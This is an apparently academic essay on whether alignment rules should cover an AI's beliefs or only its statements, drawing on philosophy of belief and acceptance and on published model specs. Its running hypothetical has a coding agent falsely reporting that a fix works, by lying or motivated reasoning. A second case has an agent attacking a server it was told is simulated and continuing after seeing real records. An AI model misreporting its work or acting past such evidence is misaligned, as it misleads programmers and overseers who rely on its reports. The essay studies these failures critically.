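# Should alignment norms govern an AI's internal beliefs or only its assertions?

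## Two ways an AI can mislead, and the rules that address each

AI companies publish rules for how their systems should behave, and many of these rules concern honesty. In the narrow sense, an honest speaker asserts only what she believes. But a sincere speaker can still mislead people if she formed her beliefs on bad grounds. Philosophers have long treated the standards for asserting something and for believing it as separate subjects. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, disagree about whether the rules should cover only a system's statements or also the beliefs behind them.

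For example, a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, to fix a bug. The agent changes the code and runs the project's tests. One test fails, but the agent reports that "the fix works".

In one version of the story, a lying agent concludes from the failed test that the bug is still there but tells the programmer it is fixed. In the other, a biased agent dismisses the failed test as a fluke because it is close to finishing, and now believes that the fix works. The programmer reads the same three words in both versions and releases the same broken code.

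It is reasonable to suspect a fluke, since software tests sometimes fail at random because a network was slow or two processes ran in an unlucky order. An agent that reran the test twenty times without another failure would have decent grounds for dismissing the original one. The biased agent could easily have done this but didn't, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Whether a belief is well formed therefore depends on how the agent arrived at it, and two agents can hold the same belief when only one has good grounds for it.

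When an agent says "the fix works", its belief about the fix may be well or poorly founded, and its report may be sincere or insincere, which gives four cases.

| | Sincere assertion | Insincere assertion |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief well formed** | The agent reruns the failed test many times, sees no further failure, and believes that the fix works. | The lying agent: it concludes from the failed test that the fix does not work. |
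| **Belief badly formed** | The biased agent: it dismisses the failed test because it is close to finishing, and believes that the fix works. | The agent takes an unrelated warning for a failure without reading it, and believes that the fix does not work. |

In the bottom right case, the report may well be true. The agent misjudged a good fix and then lied about its judgment, so the programmer ends up correctly informed by luck. In the top left case, the careful agent may be wrong because no test covers the bug. Truth is therefore separate from both sincerity and good grounds. Under a rule of truthfulness, which permits only true assertions whatever the speaker believes, an unlucky careful agent would be in violation and a lucky liar would not.

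### Some machinery

Such an agent usually runs on a language model, a program that takes in text, computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, and writes by picking one piece at a time. Developers first train the model to predict a large body of existing text, then train it further by reinforcement. In reinforcement, the model attempts a task, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader that reads only the final report will give the lying agent and the biased agent the same score.

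*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. The lack of oversight matters here because a programmer who doesn't watch the tests run relies mostly on the agent's report.

Besides an agent's report, researchers can examine its chain of thought and its activations. The chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The lying agent might write "the test still fails, but I'll say it's done", while the biased agent might write "probably a flaky test, moving on". Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each piece of text. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to estimate some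 property, such as whether the model represents a sentence as true. In the simplest picture, a probe would contradict the lying agent's report and agree with the biased agent's. Whether this holds for real models is an empirical question.

"Belief" here means a state that represents something as true and guides what the system says and does across many situations. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. For example, an agent that has just seen a test fail might have a credence of 0.2 that its fix works. An agent is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the claims it holds with 70 per cent confidence are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

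### The dispute over honesty

*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) describes an ongoing disagreement over whether to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness or honesty. Evans and colleagues (2021) argued for truthfulness. They reasoned that a system that only has to state what it believes has an incentive to adjust its beliefs to whatever it would benefit from saying, and that it may still state falsehoods out of negligence. Laskowski (2025) defended honesty as the target and argued that honest AI systems are aligned AI systems. Bengio and colleagues (2026) similarly proposed honesty as the key property that makes powerful AI safe.

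The biased agent is honest in the narrow sense, since it said what it believed. If that kind of honesty were enough for safety, the programmer's broken release would have to count as a safe outcome, or at least as someone else's responsibility.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that the narrow sense of honesty is too thin, and that worries about training AI systems to be honest arise only from using it. On their broader definition, an act is honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. For speech, they add a requirement called Consideration, under which whether a speaker can honestly say something depends partly on whether she has reason to think that the listener, given what he has at stake, would not rely on it if he had her evidence. The biased agent has a failed test in its records, and a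 programmer about to release the code would not rely on "the fix works" after seeing that test. The agent's report would then seem to fall short of honesty in the broad sense, even though it is sincere.

This result is attractive, but it depends on building a standard of evidence into the definition of "honesty". Anyone who accepts that broad definition has already agreed that sincerity is not enough. They can still disagree about whether the standard of evidence should apply to the agent's assertions or to the reasoning that precedes them. The choice matters when the agent acts on its bad belief without saying anything, for instance by deleting the old version of the code, because a standard for assertions would not cover that action. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues apply honesty to acts other than speech, but only for systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, which is a demanding condition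 for a rule about coding software.

### What the published rules cover

The most detailed public rulebook is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". This focus on behaviour is typical of the field. The *Singapore Consensus* defines alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, but notes that the current emphasis tends to fall on behaviour. Even so, the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains several kinds of rules.

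Most of the rules on honesty govern statements. By default, the assistant must not mislead people by intentionally saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would change their understanding. It also must not tell white lies, such as assuring a user who has cheated on his girlfriend that she is sure to forgive him. Under a separate guideline, the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. That guideline ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Another rule demands truthfulness, requiring all factual claims about the world to be correct.

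Only the lying agent breaks the rule against lying, because the biased agent did not intend to say anything untrue. The biased agent does break the rule on correct claims, and its report ranks lowest because it is a confident wrong answer. But the ranking depends only on the answer, so an agent that rushed to a false conclusion scores as badly as one that reached it after every reasonable check.

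Other sentences in the Spec govern thinking. Under them, the assistant should avoid reasoning mistakes that lead from correct assumptions to invalid conclusions. Where such mistakes seem likely, it should sanity-check its answer or compare several ways of solving the problem. If it isn't confident enough, it should use a tool to gather more information, hedge, or explain that it cannot answer confidently. These are effectively norms about belief, and rerunning the failed test is the sort of check they recommend.

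Under the Spec, the assistant should gather more evidence when its confidence is low and double-check when an error seems likely. Motivated reasoning, which means searching for or weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one has a stake in, raises confidence and makes error seem unlikely. The biased agent could therefore follow both instructions and never rerun the test. The stated purpose of the checks is also to avoid presenting invalid conclusions to the user, so the Spec treats good reasoning here mainly as a means to good answers.

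None of these rules on accuracy refers to the assistant having a stake in the conclusion. The closest is the rule against sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts), under which the assistant should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. A rule against motivated reasoning could take the same form, because the sycophancy rule identifies an influence, the user's approval, that should carry no weight. Replacing "agreeing with the user" with "being nearly done" would make the rule apply to the biased agent. It is less clear whether a "stance" is something the assistant thinks or only something it says, and OpenAI did not need to decide this to prohibit flattery.

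OpenAI treats the chain of thought more loosely. It hides this reasoning from users and developers, except potentially in summary, partly because it may include "unaligned content" such as reasoning about answers that would violate the Spec. This suggests that the company does not expect the reasoning to meet every standard it sets for the reply. Some latitude is sensible, since a model may need to consider a bad answer in order to reject it. That justifies letting a model consider whether a failed test was a fluke, but not letting it settle on that explanation because the work is almost over.

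Other rules govern what the assistant takes as given when it acts, rather than its sincerity or beliefs. When information is incomplete, the assistant should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. It may proceed on an informed guess or take a conservative action that limits irreversible consequences. For example, an agent could be instructed to keep a copy of the old code even if it is quite sure that its fix works.

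The Spec also shows why a company might want separate rules for speech and belief. OpenAI lets developers and users override the rule against lying with an explicit instruction. In one of its examples, a developer tells a bot named Fred to deflect questions about which model it runs on, and the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. In another, a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article and gets them. What an assistant may say depends on the job, but it is much harder to think of a job that requires it to misjudge which model it runs on or what the unemployment rate is. Formally, though, the rule on reasoning errors has the same "user" level of authority as the rule against lying, so an explicit instruction could override it too.

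OpenAI keeps revising the document. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), a December 2025 update mainly concerned teenage users. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises bears directly on how well an assistant reasons, because an unsupported premise can undermine a conclusion even when the assistant states it sincerely.

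Anthropic takes a different approach with its Claude models. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company explains its reasons at length, whereas an earlier version listed standalone principles. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training and wants Claude to exercise judgment in situations that no rule covers. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues quote the constitution as calling honesty "a core aspect" of the company's vision for Claude's ethical character, and Anthropic's summary treats honesty as part of being broadly ethical. Because good judgment depends largely on how one thinks, a document that aims at judgment cannot govern only what Claude says.

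Anthropic writes in its summary that it wants Claude to put human oversight above even its ethics for now, partly because current models can do harm through "mistaken beliefs". Oversight lets a person stop the model without knowing whether the mistake came from missing information or from a convenient inference. But the person still has to notice the mistake in time, which is harder when the model sincerely reports that all is well.

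### Between dishonesty and incompetence

AI safety researchers often sort a system's false statements into two kinds. Dishonesty is asserting something contrary to what the system internally believes, and incompetence is failing to form an accurate belief. The lying agent is dishonest. By elimination, the biased agent must be incompetent, and it is in the basic sense that it ended up with a false belief.

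The label "incompetent" fits the biased agent poorly, however, because this agent can tell a real test failure from a fluke. It would have done so if the test had failed an hour earlier or in somebody else's code. One could check this by holding the evidence fixed and varying only what the agent stands to gain. If its reading of the failed test changes, lack of skill is not the explanation. The mistakes should also differ. An incompetent agent might reject good fixes about as readily as it accepts bad ones, whereas a biased agent should err more often towards concluding that the work is done.

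The usual remedies for incompetence are better training data and answers that cite their sources. These would help an agent that did not know how to read test results, but it is less clear that they would help one that knew how and had a reason not to look closely. Such motivated reasoning does not fit well under either dishonesty or incompetence, so a developer who relies on those two categories may treat a bias as a gap in knowledge.

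An agent may also proceed as if something were true without settling whether it is, a possibility that the security incidents involving Claude models in 2026 made pressing. With that case included, there are four main answers to the question of what the rules should govern:

- Govern statements only: the agent must not report that a fix works when it believes otherwise, and must say so when it is unsure.
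- Govern statements and their accuracy: the agent is at fault for a false "the fix works", whatever it believed.
- Govern belief formation too: the agent must not discount a failed test because it would like to be finished.
- Govern what the system takes for granted when it acts: whatever the agent believes, it must not proceed as though the fix works until it has accounted for the failed test.

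## What an AI's belief would be, and how it differs from acceptance

To accept a claim is to use it as a premise for reasoning or acting in some context, whether or not one believes it. A coding agent that proceeds as if its fix works, without having settled whether it does, accepts that the fix works but may not believe it. L. Jonathan Cohen examines the distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), and other philosophers have applied it to lawyers, scientists and people who have to plan in a hurry. Rules for AI systems need it too, because a rule about beliefs does not obviously apply to an agent that accepted a claim without forming a belief about it.

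### How the two states differ

Cohen defines belief as a disposition to feel that something is true. Someone who believes that it is raining will normally feel this to be true whenever the question comes up. Someone who accepts it has adopted what Cohen calls "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it, and so includes it among her premises for deciding what to do or think. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, borrows the distinction but finds this definition of belief too narrow. On his account, a believer also tends to say yes when asked, draw conclusions from the claim, use it as a premise, act as if it were true, and be surprised if it turns out false. Acceptance brings much the same tendencies, but without the feeling that the claim is true.

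This is hard to apply to machines, since nobody knows whether a language model feels anything to be the case. A standard example shows four other differences between belief and acceptance. *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* (Soter) describes a lawyer who concludes from the evidence that her client is guilty, but accepts his innocence while she tries the case. Her reasons for accepting it are professional and have no bearing on whether he did it. She chose to accept his innocence, but she could not simply decide to believe it. She accepts it only in court, and over brunch with friends she goes back to what she believes. She might be 80 per cent sure of his guilt, but her acceptance of his innocence has no degrees, because the defence either relies on it or doesn't.

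Belief is involuntary, responds to evidence, carries over from one context to another and comes in degrees. Acceptance is chosen, can rest on practical grounds, can be limited to one context and, at least for Cohen, is all or nothing.

Each of these marks can be disputed. Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, tried to explain why people cannot believe at will, reported that he had failed, and left open whether they sometimes can. Alston is uneasy about degrees of belief and suspects that outright belief leaves no room for doubt. He also grants that people have some indirect influence over their beliefs, for instance by considering only one side. Similarly, the biased agent may not have chosen its belief that the fix works, but it influenced that belief by not rerunning the test, and a rule can require it to rerun the test.

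Many philosophers doubt that anyone can have a duty to believe something for moral or practical reasons, because people cannot believe things at will and nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. Soter proposes recasting such duties as duties to accept. The difficulty is smaller for AI, because a developer can train a model to follow a rule about how to form beliefs even if the model cannot believe things at will.

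The need to accept things extends well beyond lawyers. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it is equally relevant. The essay's 1999 reprint begins with agents who have limited resources and need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. They make partial plans and fill in the details as they go, ruling out options that would conflict with what they already intend or believe. They cannot reopen every question at every step. For example, someone planning a house move might budget for the most expensive van while expecting to pay less, but if a friend proposed a bet on the final price, she would use her real estimate. Bratman insists that this is more than supposing or pretending, and the example supports him because she actually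 sets the money aside.

Much of what a coding agent takes for granted is like this. It cannot verify that every library behaves as documented, so it proceeds on the premise that they all do.

Van Fraassen used acceptance differently in *The Scientific Image* (1980), a book about the aim of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), he held that a scientist who accepts a theory need believe only that it is empirically adequate, or roughly, that it is right about what people can observe. *Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen 2001) gives the example of light. When someone flips a switch, people see the tables and chairs but not the light itself. A person could grant that a theory of light particles fits everything she sees while remaining agnostic about whether light exists. Acceptance in this sense still includes a belief, but one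 weaker than belief in the theory itself. An agent could likewise rely on its diagnosis of a bug because the diagnosis predicts which tests will fail, without taking a view on whether it identifies the real cause.

Philosophers also use "acceptance" differently in relation to belief. Soter reports that Stalnaker counts belief as one kind of acceptance, alongside presupposition, postulation and assumption. For Cohen, a person accepts whatever she uses as a premise, whether or not she also believes it. Soter follows Bratman in reserving "acceptance" for cases where people rely on something other than what they believe. Cohen's usage is the most convenient for AI, because an observer can often see that an agent is relying on a claim well before finding out whether the agent believes it.

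Soter also proposes that, because beliefs guide thought by default, a person who accepts something against her belief has to notice when the belief is about to affect her reasoning, block it and redirect her thinking. Drawing on psychological research into how people regulate their emotions, Soter argues that people have the mental capacities to do this, but that it takes effort. A person who did it perfectly could therefore behave exactly like a believer even though her mental processes were quite different. If language models worked this way, researchers might find a suppressed belief behind an accepted premise. But a model that reads "assume the server is down" might instead simply produce text that fits, without having to block anything or make any effort.

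### Three accounts of belief

Whether a language model has beliefs depends partly on what beliefs are, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes several accounts, three of which matter most here.

On representational accounts, a believer has something in her head that stands for the claim and plays the right role in her thinking. The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that stores a sentence in its machine language meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. The robot counts as believing this because it retrieves the sentence when relevant, such as when someone asks what water consists of. As far as anyone knows, a language model stores no such sentences, but it might represent claims in patterns of activation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*,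 recommend distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle would be some pattern in the network, and the content would be that the fix works. On their definition, a representation has the function of carrying information and thereby driving appropriate behaviour, so a pattern that merely accompanies working fixes would not qualify.

On dispositional accounts, belief depends on a subject's dispositions, and the inner machinery behind them is incidental. Suppose an alien called Rudolfo becomes a tax lawyer and follows American football. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is or isn't inside him, because he is disposed to talk and act accordingly. More liberal versions also include private dispositions, such as silently drawing a conclusion. Otherwise they would misdescribe someone in Moscow in 1937 who thinks Stalin's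 purges are wrong but never says so. Similarly, a dispositionalist would look for the lying agent's belief in its chain of thought, or in what it does when nobody has asked for a report.

The third account, interpretationism, ties belief to the practice of making sense of behaviour. A woman boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. An observer who supposes she believes a hurricane may be coming sees at once how these actions are related, whereas an observer using only physics would struggle to. Daniel Dennett holds that having the belief is nothing more than being interpretable in this way. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs too. He also accepts, as Donald Davidson did, that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit the behaviour equally well, in which case there may be no fact about what the subject believes.

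The last two accounts make it fairly easy for machines to have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that every viable interpretationist theory, and every viable theory in a narrow class of dispositional ones, predicts that language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs and desires. This conclusion is strong partly because the theories require so little. The paper notes that some versions of interpretationism might attribute beliefs to thermometers, and that such cases could motivate adding further background conditions. Adding enough of these conditions can exclude language agents too.

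The three accounts mostly agree that the biased agent believes the fix works. Something in it presumably encodes that the fix works and shapes what it does next. It is disposed to say so and to build on the fix, and an observer predicts it best by supposing that it has this belief. The accounts disagree about a system that behaves just like this agent but relies on many separate shortcuts, with no single internal state responsible. A dispositionalist would still call this belief, while a strict representationalist would not.

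Many philosophers are functionalists, who define a belief by its typical causes and effects. Perception and inference produce beliefs, which lead to intentions and assertions. Dispositional accounts define a belief by its effects alone. This difference matters for rules because a belief-level norm is largely about causes, and applying it requires knowing whether the belief came from a failed test or from the wish to be finished. A developer who identifies beliefs purely by their effects will therefore need separate information about how the agent arrived at them.

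### Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions

With people, economists have a neat way of finding out how strongly someone believes something. They pay her according to her forecast. Under the Brier rule, a person who reports a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If her actual credence is *p*, her expected payment is

1 − *p*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *p*)*x*²

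The derivative of this with respect to *x* is 2(*p* − *x*), so she does best by reporting *x* = *p*, exactly what she believes.

A language model cannot collect the money and might not care about it if it could. Partly for this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, a mechanism the model uses to tag sentences as true or false and then decide what to write. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to infer beliefs from it alone, since models only produced text and did no long-term planning. That was fair at the time but is much less so for agents that now work for hours with real tools. Looking inside is still worthwhile because an agent under pressure may behave in ways that hide what it believes.

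They set out four conditions, each of which a representation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the representation should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a foreign speaker, where one starts with simple topics, such as whether it is raining, before harder ones, such as monetary policy. They chose to ask for true beliefs rather than reasonable ones, partly because reasonableness is much harder to test and partly because true beliefs are what would explain a model's success. Accuracy is not enough, because the true sentences in any usable test set will tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, and the representation could be tracking one of those instead.

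**Coherence** requires that the representation respect logic and probability, and that it not change when a sentence is rephrased. A model that represents "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as true should still do so when the two halves are swapped. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model should assign probability 1 to the claim that the number is either even or odd.

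**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers and job candidates alike. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because a model might track truth differently for different subjects, in a way that people could not easily read. Early results suggested that simple methods generalize poorly even between plain and negated sentences.

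**Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces an output. Suppose a model represents as true the claim that umbrellas keep people dry, and recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers alter its activations so that it represents this claim as false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

These conditions are meant to establish whether something is a belief, not whether it is a good one. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that a method that works on true beliefs will later reveal systematically false ones. Such a method could then identify the biased agent's belief as a false one in an otherwise reliable representation, but it would not by itself explain how the belief formed.

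The conditions also don't cleanly separate belief from acceptance. The lawyer uses her client's innocence as a premise throughout the trial, and her case is consistent, so within the courtroom the premise largely meets the conditions of use and coherence. One would have to observe her outside the trial to find out that she doesn't believe it. The closest thing to such a check that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss is stability over time, but they hold off on making it a condition because researchers lack good methods for measuring it. This seems the most important gap to fill for belief-level norms.

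### Belief as acting on what one has observed

Francis Ward and colleagues (2023) take nearly the opposite approach and define belief without looking inside the agent. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates their definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it observes that the claim is true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim is false. If it would act the same either way, its behaviour does not reveal any belief about the claim. An experimenter can check this by changing what the agent observes and watching what it does.

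The second half of the definition excludes behaviour that would be the same whatever the agent had observed. In court, the lawyer acts as though she had seen proof of her client's innocence, but she would presumably still contest the charge if she had seen proof of his guilt, so her defence does not show that she believes him innocent. Likewise, the lying agent would report that the fix works whatever it had observed, so under the definition its report rightly does not count as evidence of what it believes.

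Ward and colleagues' definition of belief does less well with people who accept things provisionally. Alston describes the captain of a defensive football team who thinks the opposing side will most likely run straight up the middle, but is not at all sure. He has to line up his players somehow, so he accepts that this is the play and arranges them to stop it. He acts just as he would if he had observed the play being called, and would act differently if he had observed another. The definition therefore counts him as believing it, although Alston offers him as an example of someone who accepts a claim he does not believe.

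Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that its fix works, and must either release the code or hold it back. Releasing a working fix gains *G* and releasing a broken one loses *L*, so releasing is worthwhile when 0.7*G* is greater than 0.3*L*. If *L* equals *G*, the agent releases the code, as it would if it had observed that the fix works, so on the definition it believes that the fix works. If *L* is nine times *G*, it holds the code back, as it would if it had observed that the fix is broken, so on the definition it believes that the fix is broken. The agent's evidence and credence are the same in both cases, and only the stakes differ.

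A state that varies with the stakes has one of the main marks of acceptance, and Starace and colleagues present the definition under the heading "Belief as Acceptance". The definition may be enough for studying deception, since a victim who acts on a falsehood is harmed whether or not she was sure of it. But it is a poor basis for a rule about how agents form beliefs, because the agent that held its code back was only being careful and had not misjudged the evidence.

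Watching the agent across many decisions gives better evidence of what it believes. An agent with a fixed credence of 0.7 will release code whenever *L*/(*L* + *G*) is below 0.7 and hold it back whenever the ratio is above that, so its switching point reveals its credence. Decision theorists have long inferred people's beliefs from their preferences in a similar way. If the switching point is steady, the agent is weighing risks. It looks more like wishful thinking, which is believing something more strongly because its truth would be welcome, if the agent's estimate that the fix works rises whenever success would bring a larger gain, though the evidence is unchanged. The method works only if the experimenter knows what the agent values, which is a large assumption for language models.

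Researchers who build lie detectors need a definition they can apply to thousands of transcripts, and Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, offer one. A model believes a statement in a given context if any of three things holds:

- The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it.
- The model contradicts the statement when the context pressures it to do so, but affirms it once researchers remove the pressure.
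- Developers or researchers trained the model on text that it could not have learned to predict well without absorbing the statement.

They do not claim to have settled what belief is, and their definition is a sensible compromise for labelling data. But it makes the biased agent count as the lying agent. With the deadline close, the agent says that the bug is gone, and without the deadline it would say that the bug is still there. By the second criterion, it believes even under pressure that the bug is still there, so its report is a knowing falsehood. The same follows from the first criterion if the failed test counts as clear evidence. This classification depends on the assumption that pressure changes what a model says but not what it believes. That may often be true, but it cannot be taken for granted in a study of whether motivated reasoning occurs.

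### Role-play, stipulated premises and changes of wording

Suppose a user asks a model to play a ship's doctor in 1750 who blames fevers on bad air, and the model confidently advises opening the portholes. The model adopted the claim about bad air on request, for the sake of the story, and will drop it when the story ends, so by the usual criteria it does not believe the claim. It may not even accept it in Bratman's sense, if it does not rely on the claim outside the fiction. We could test this by seeing how the model responds when the user mentions a real fever. If it steps out of the role to recommend a doctor, it was only pretending. If it recommends opening a window, the claim has begun to guide its real advice, and having adopted it for a story does little to excuse that.

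The helpful assistant is arguably itself a part, which developers trained the model to play, so the model never steps out of character entirely. But unlike the claims that guide the ship's doctor, those that guide the assistant do so across a very wide range of conversations and tasks, including ones with real consequences. On a dispositional account, that is most of what belief requires.

In a harder case, an operator sets up a security exercise and writes in the prompt, "you are in a simulation". The agent then attacks a server as though nobody could get hurt. It could have taken the operator's sentence in at least two ways. It could have treated it as testimony, and believed it was in a simulation because someone in a position to know said so. Or it could have treated it as a stipulation, like "assume that the client is innocent", and proceeded on that basis without a settled view of whether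 it was true.

The two agents do the same thing as long as everything goes as expected, but they should act differently when the server returns what look like a real company's customer records. A belief that rests on testimony ought to weaken when contrary evidence comes in. An accepted premise never rested on evidence, so nothing forces it to weaken, though the agent may now have excellent reasons to stop relying on it. An agent may also believe the premise and hold on to it against the evidence because the exercise is nearly complete. This agent will also continue, and its actions alone will not distinguish it from the one that never asked whether the premise was true. A neutral question might help, such as how likely it is that the server belongs to a real company. An agent that had only accepted the premise could answer "quite likely" without changing its mind, whereas one with an entrenched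 belief should say that it is unlikely.

One standard mark of belief is that it carries over from one context to another. This needs adjusting for AI because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a standard model starts each conversation with no memory of the last and loses whatever it learned from a prompt. What it learns from a prompt can still be a belief, so a fairer test is whether the claim carries over within the conversation, from the task where the prompt introduced it to other questions where it is relevant. A model that treats the server as simulated when attacking it, but as real when estimating the legal risk, has probably accepted the premise only for the sake of the attack.

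Some models' answers change with the wording of the question. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine extracting very different beliefs from a model for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", and ask what the model would really believe. It may have no belief on the matter. Its beliefs may instead be fragmented, so that different questions draw on different stores of information, as some philosophers think happens in people. Or the model may represent both sentences consistently, and the researchers' method of reading its beliefs may be faulty. An interpretationist could add that there may be no fact about what the model believes here.

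A programmer deciding whether to trust an agent's report can test which changes in wording change its answers. Suppose the agent answers yes to "Is the bug still there?" but writes "fixed" in its summary. If its answers also vary between harmless paraphrases, it is incoherent, and a rule against lying seems irrelevant because the agent has no stable belief to contradict. If its answers stay the same under paraphrase and change only when it stands to gain, incoherence is a poor explanation, and the agent either lied or convinced itself that the bug was fixed.

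### If models have no beliefs

Some researchers think it is a mistake to talk about AI systems having beliefs. Murray Shanahan (2022) argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what developers trained a system to do with how the system does it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans keep track of the truth in many domains because doing so helped. Tracking which claims are true might likewise help a model predict text about the world.

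The reply shows that models could have beliefs, but not that they do. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this, saying that if no internal representation meets their conditions, it probably won't be very useful to describe models as having beliefs. They also set aside some objections, such as doubts about whether a model's internal states refer to anything in the world. A few philosophers are more radical and question belief even in humans. Eliminativists think that a mature science of the mind will find no place for it. Instrumentalists say that attributing beliefs is useful for prediction but that no definite facts underlie the attributions, though some grant that beliefs are as real as the equator.

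A system without beliefs cannot be honest or dishonest in the narrow sense, because that kind of honesty depends on belief. If AI systems have no beliefs, both belief-level norms and honesty norms have nothing to govern. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues wrote that characterising AI honesty first requires characterising AI beliefs, and that it was unclear what beliefs, if any, the systems of the time had. A consistent sceptic about AI beliefs who wants to govern statements therefore has to give up sincerity and rely on truthfulness instead.

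Most of what belief-level norms require can be restated as rules about how a system processes information. Someone who doubts that AI systems have beliefs can endorse these rules, just as she can require a thermostat to respond to the temperature of the room. "Do not believe that the fix works because you want to be finished" becomes a requirement that the weight the system gives a failed test should not depend on how much of the task remains. Testers can check this by varying only how much remains. A rule about revising beliefs becomes a requirement that the system's stated probability should fall when it receives contrary evidence, and that its actions should change to match. Calibration needs no restating if it is applied to the system's stated probabilities.

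She loses the ordinary way of saying how the lying agent and the biased agent differ. She can recover much of it by asking where the failed test stopped having an effect. In the lying agent, the test result still affects later work, for example by keeping the system from building on the broken fix, and it stops having an effect only when the system writes its report. In the biased agent, the result stops having an effect much earlier, and everything afterwards proceeds as if the test had passed. A developer could look for that difference, and train against either failure, without deciding whether the system believed anything.

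## Norms on assertion: sincerity, knowledge, hedging and truthfulness

To assert something is to put it forward as true, in a way that lets others hold the speaker to account if it is false. Philosophers have proposed several rules for when a speaker may do this. Four of them matter most here:

- Assert only what you believe.
- Assert only what is true.
- Assert only what you know.
- Assert only what it is reasonable for you to believe.

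Following the belief rule is honesty in the narrow sense, and following the truth rule is truthfulness. Williamson (1996), in *Knowing and asserting*, looked for rules that constitute assertion as the rules of chess constitute chess, and became the best-known defender of the knowledge rule. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argued that the knowledge rule is false and proposed the reasonable-belief rule instead.

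### Testing the rules on the same cases

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it sounds absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do". The truth rule doesn't explain what is wrong with this sentence, which could easily be true, since dogs bark whatever the speaker believes. The belief rule does explain it, because to follow that rule the speaker would have to believe that dogs bark while also believing that she doesn't believe it, which she could do only by being mistaken about her own mind. But "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds wrong too, and the belief rule doesn't explain why, because people often believe things that they admit they don't know. The knowledge rule explains both sentences. A speaker can't know both that dogs bark and that she doesn't know it, because knowing the first half would make the second half false.

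Suppose someone holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. Before the draw, she says flatly, "This ticket will lose." Many people find this improper, although she is almost certain to be right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, defenders of the knowledge rule say this is because she doesn't know that it will lose. They also point out that a listener may challenge almost any assertion by asking "How do you know?", and that the speaker can't reply that she never claimed to know. If the ticket holder had read the result in a newspaper, she could say flatly that the ticket lost, even though newspapers probably misprint results more than once in a million times. If these reactions are sound, a very high credence is not enough for a flat assertion.

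Lackey's best-known case points the other way. Stella, a devout Christian, teaches nine-year-olds. She believes in creationism on faith, though she recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she does not believe. Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that she speaks properly. Yet she breaks the belief rule and, on the usual view that knowledge requires belief, the knowledge rule too.

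The table adds the biased coding agent, which sincerely reports that its fix works after dismissing a failed test because it was nearly finished.

| Rule | "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do" | "This ticket will lose" | Stella on evolution | The biased agent's "the fix works" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Improper | Proper if she believes it | Improper | Proper |
| Truth | Proper if true | Proper if it does lose | Proper | Improper |
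| Knowledge | Improper | Improper | Improper | Improper |
| Reasonable belief | Proper for a speaker like Stella | Proper | Proper | Improper |

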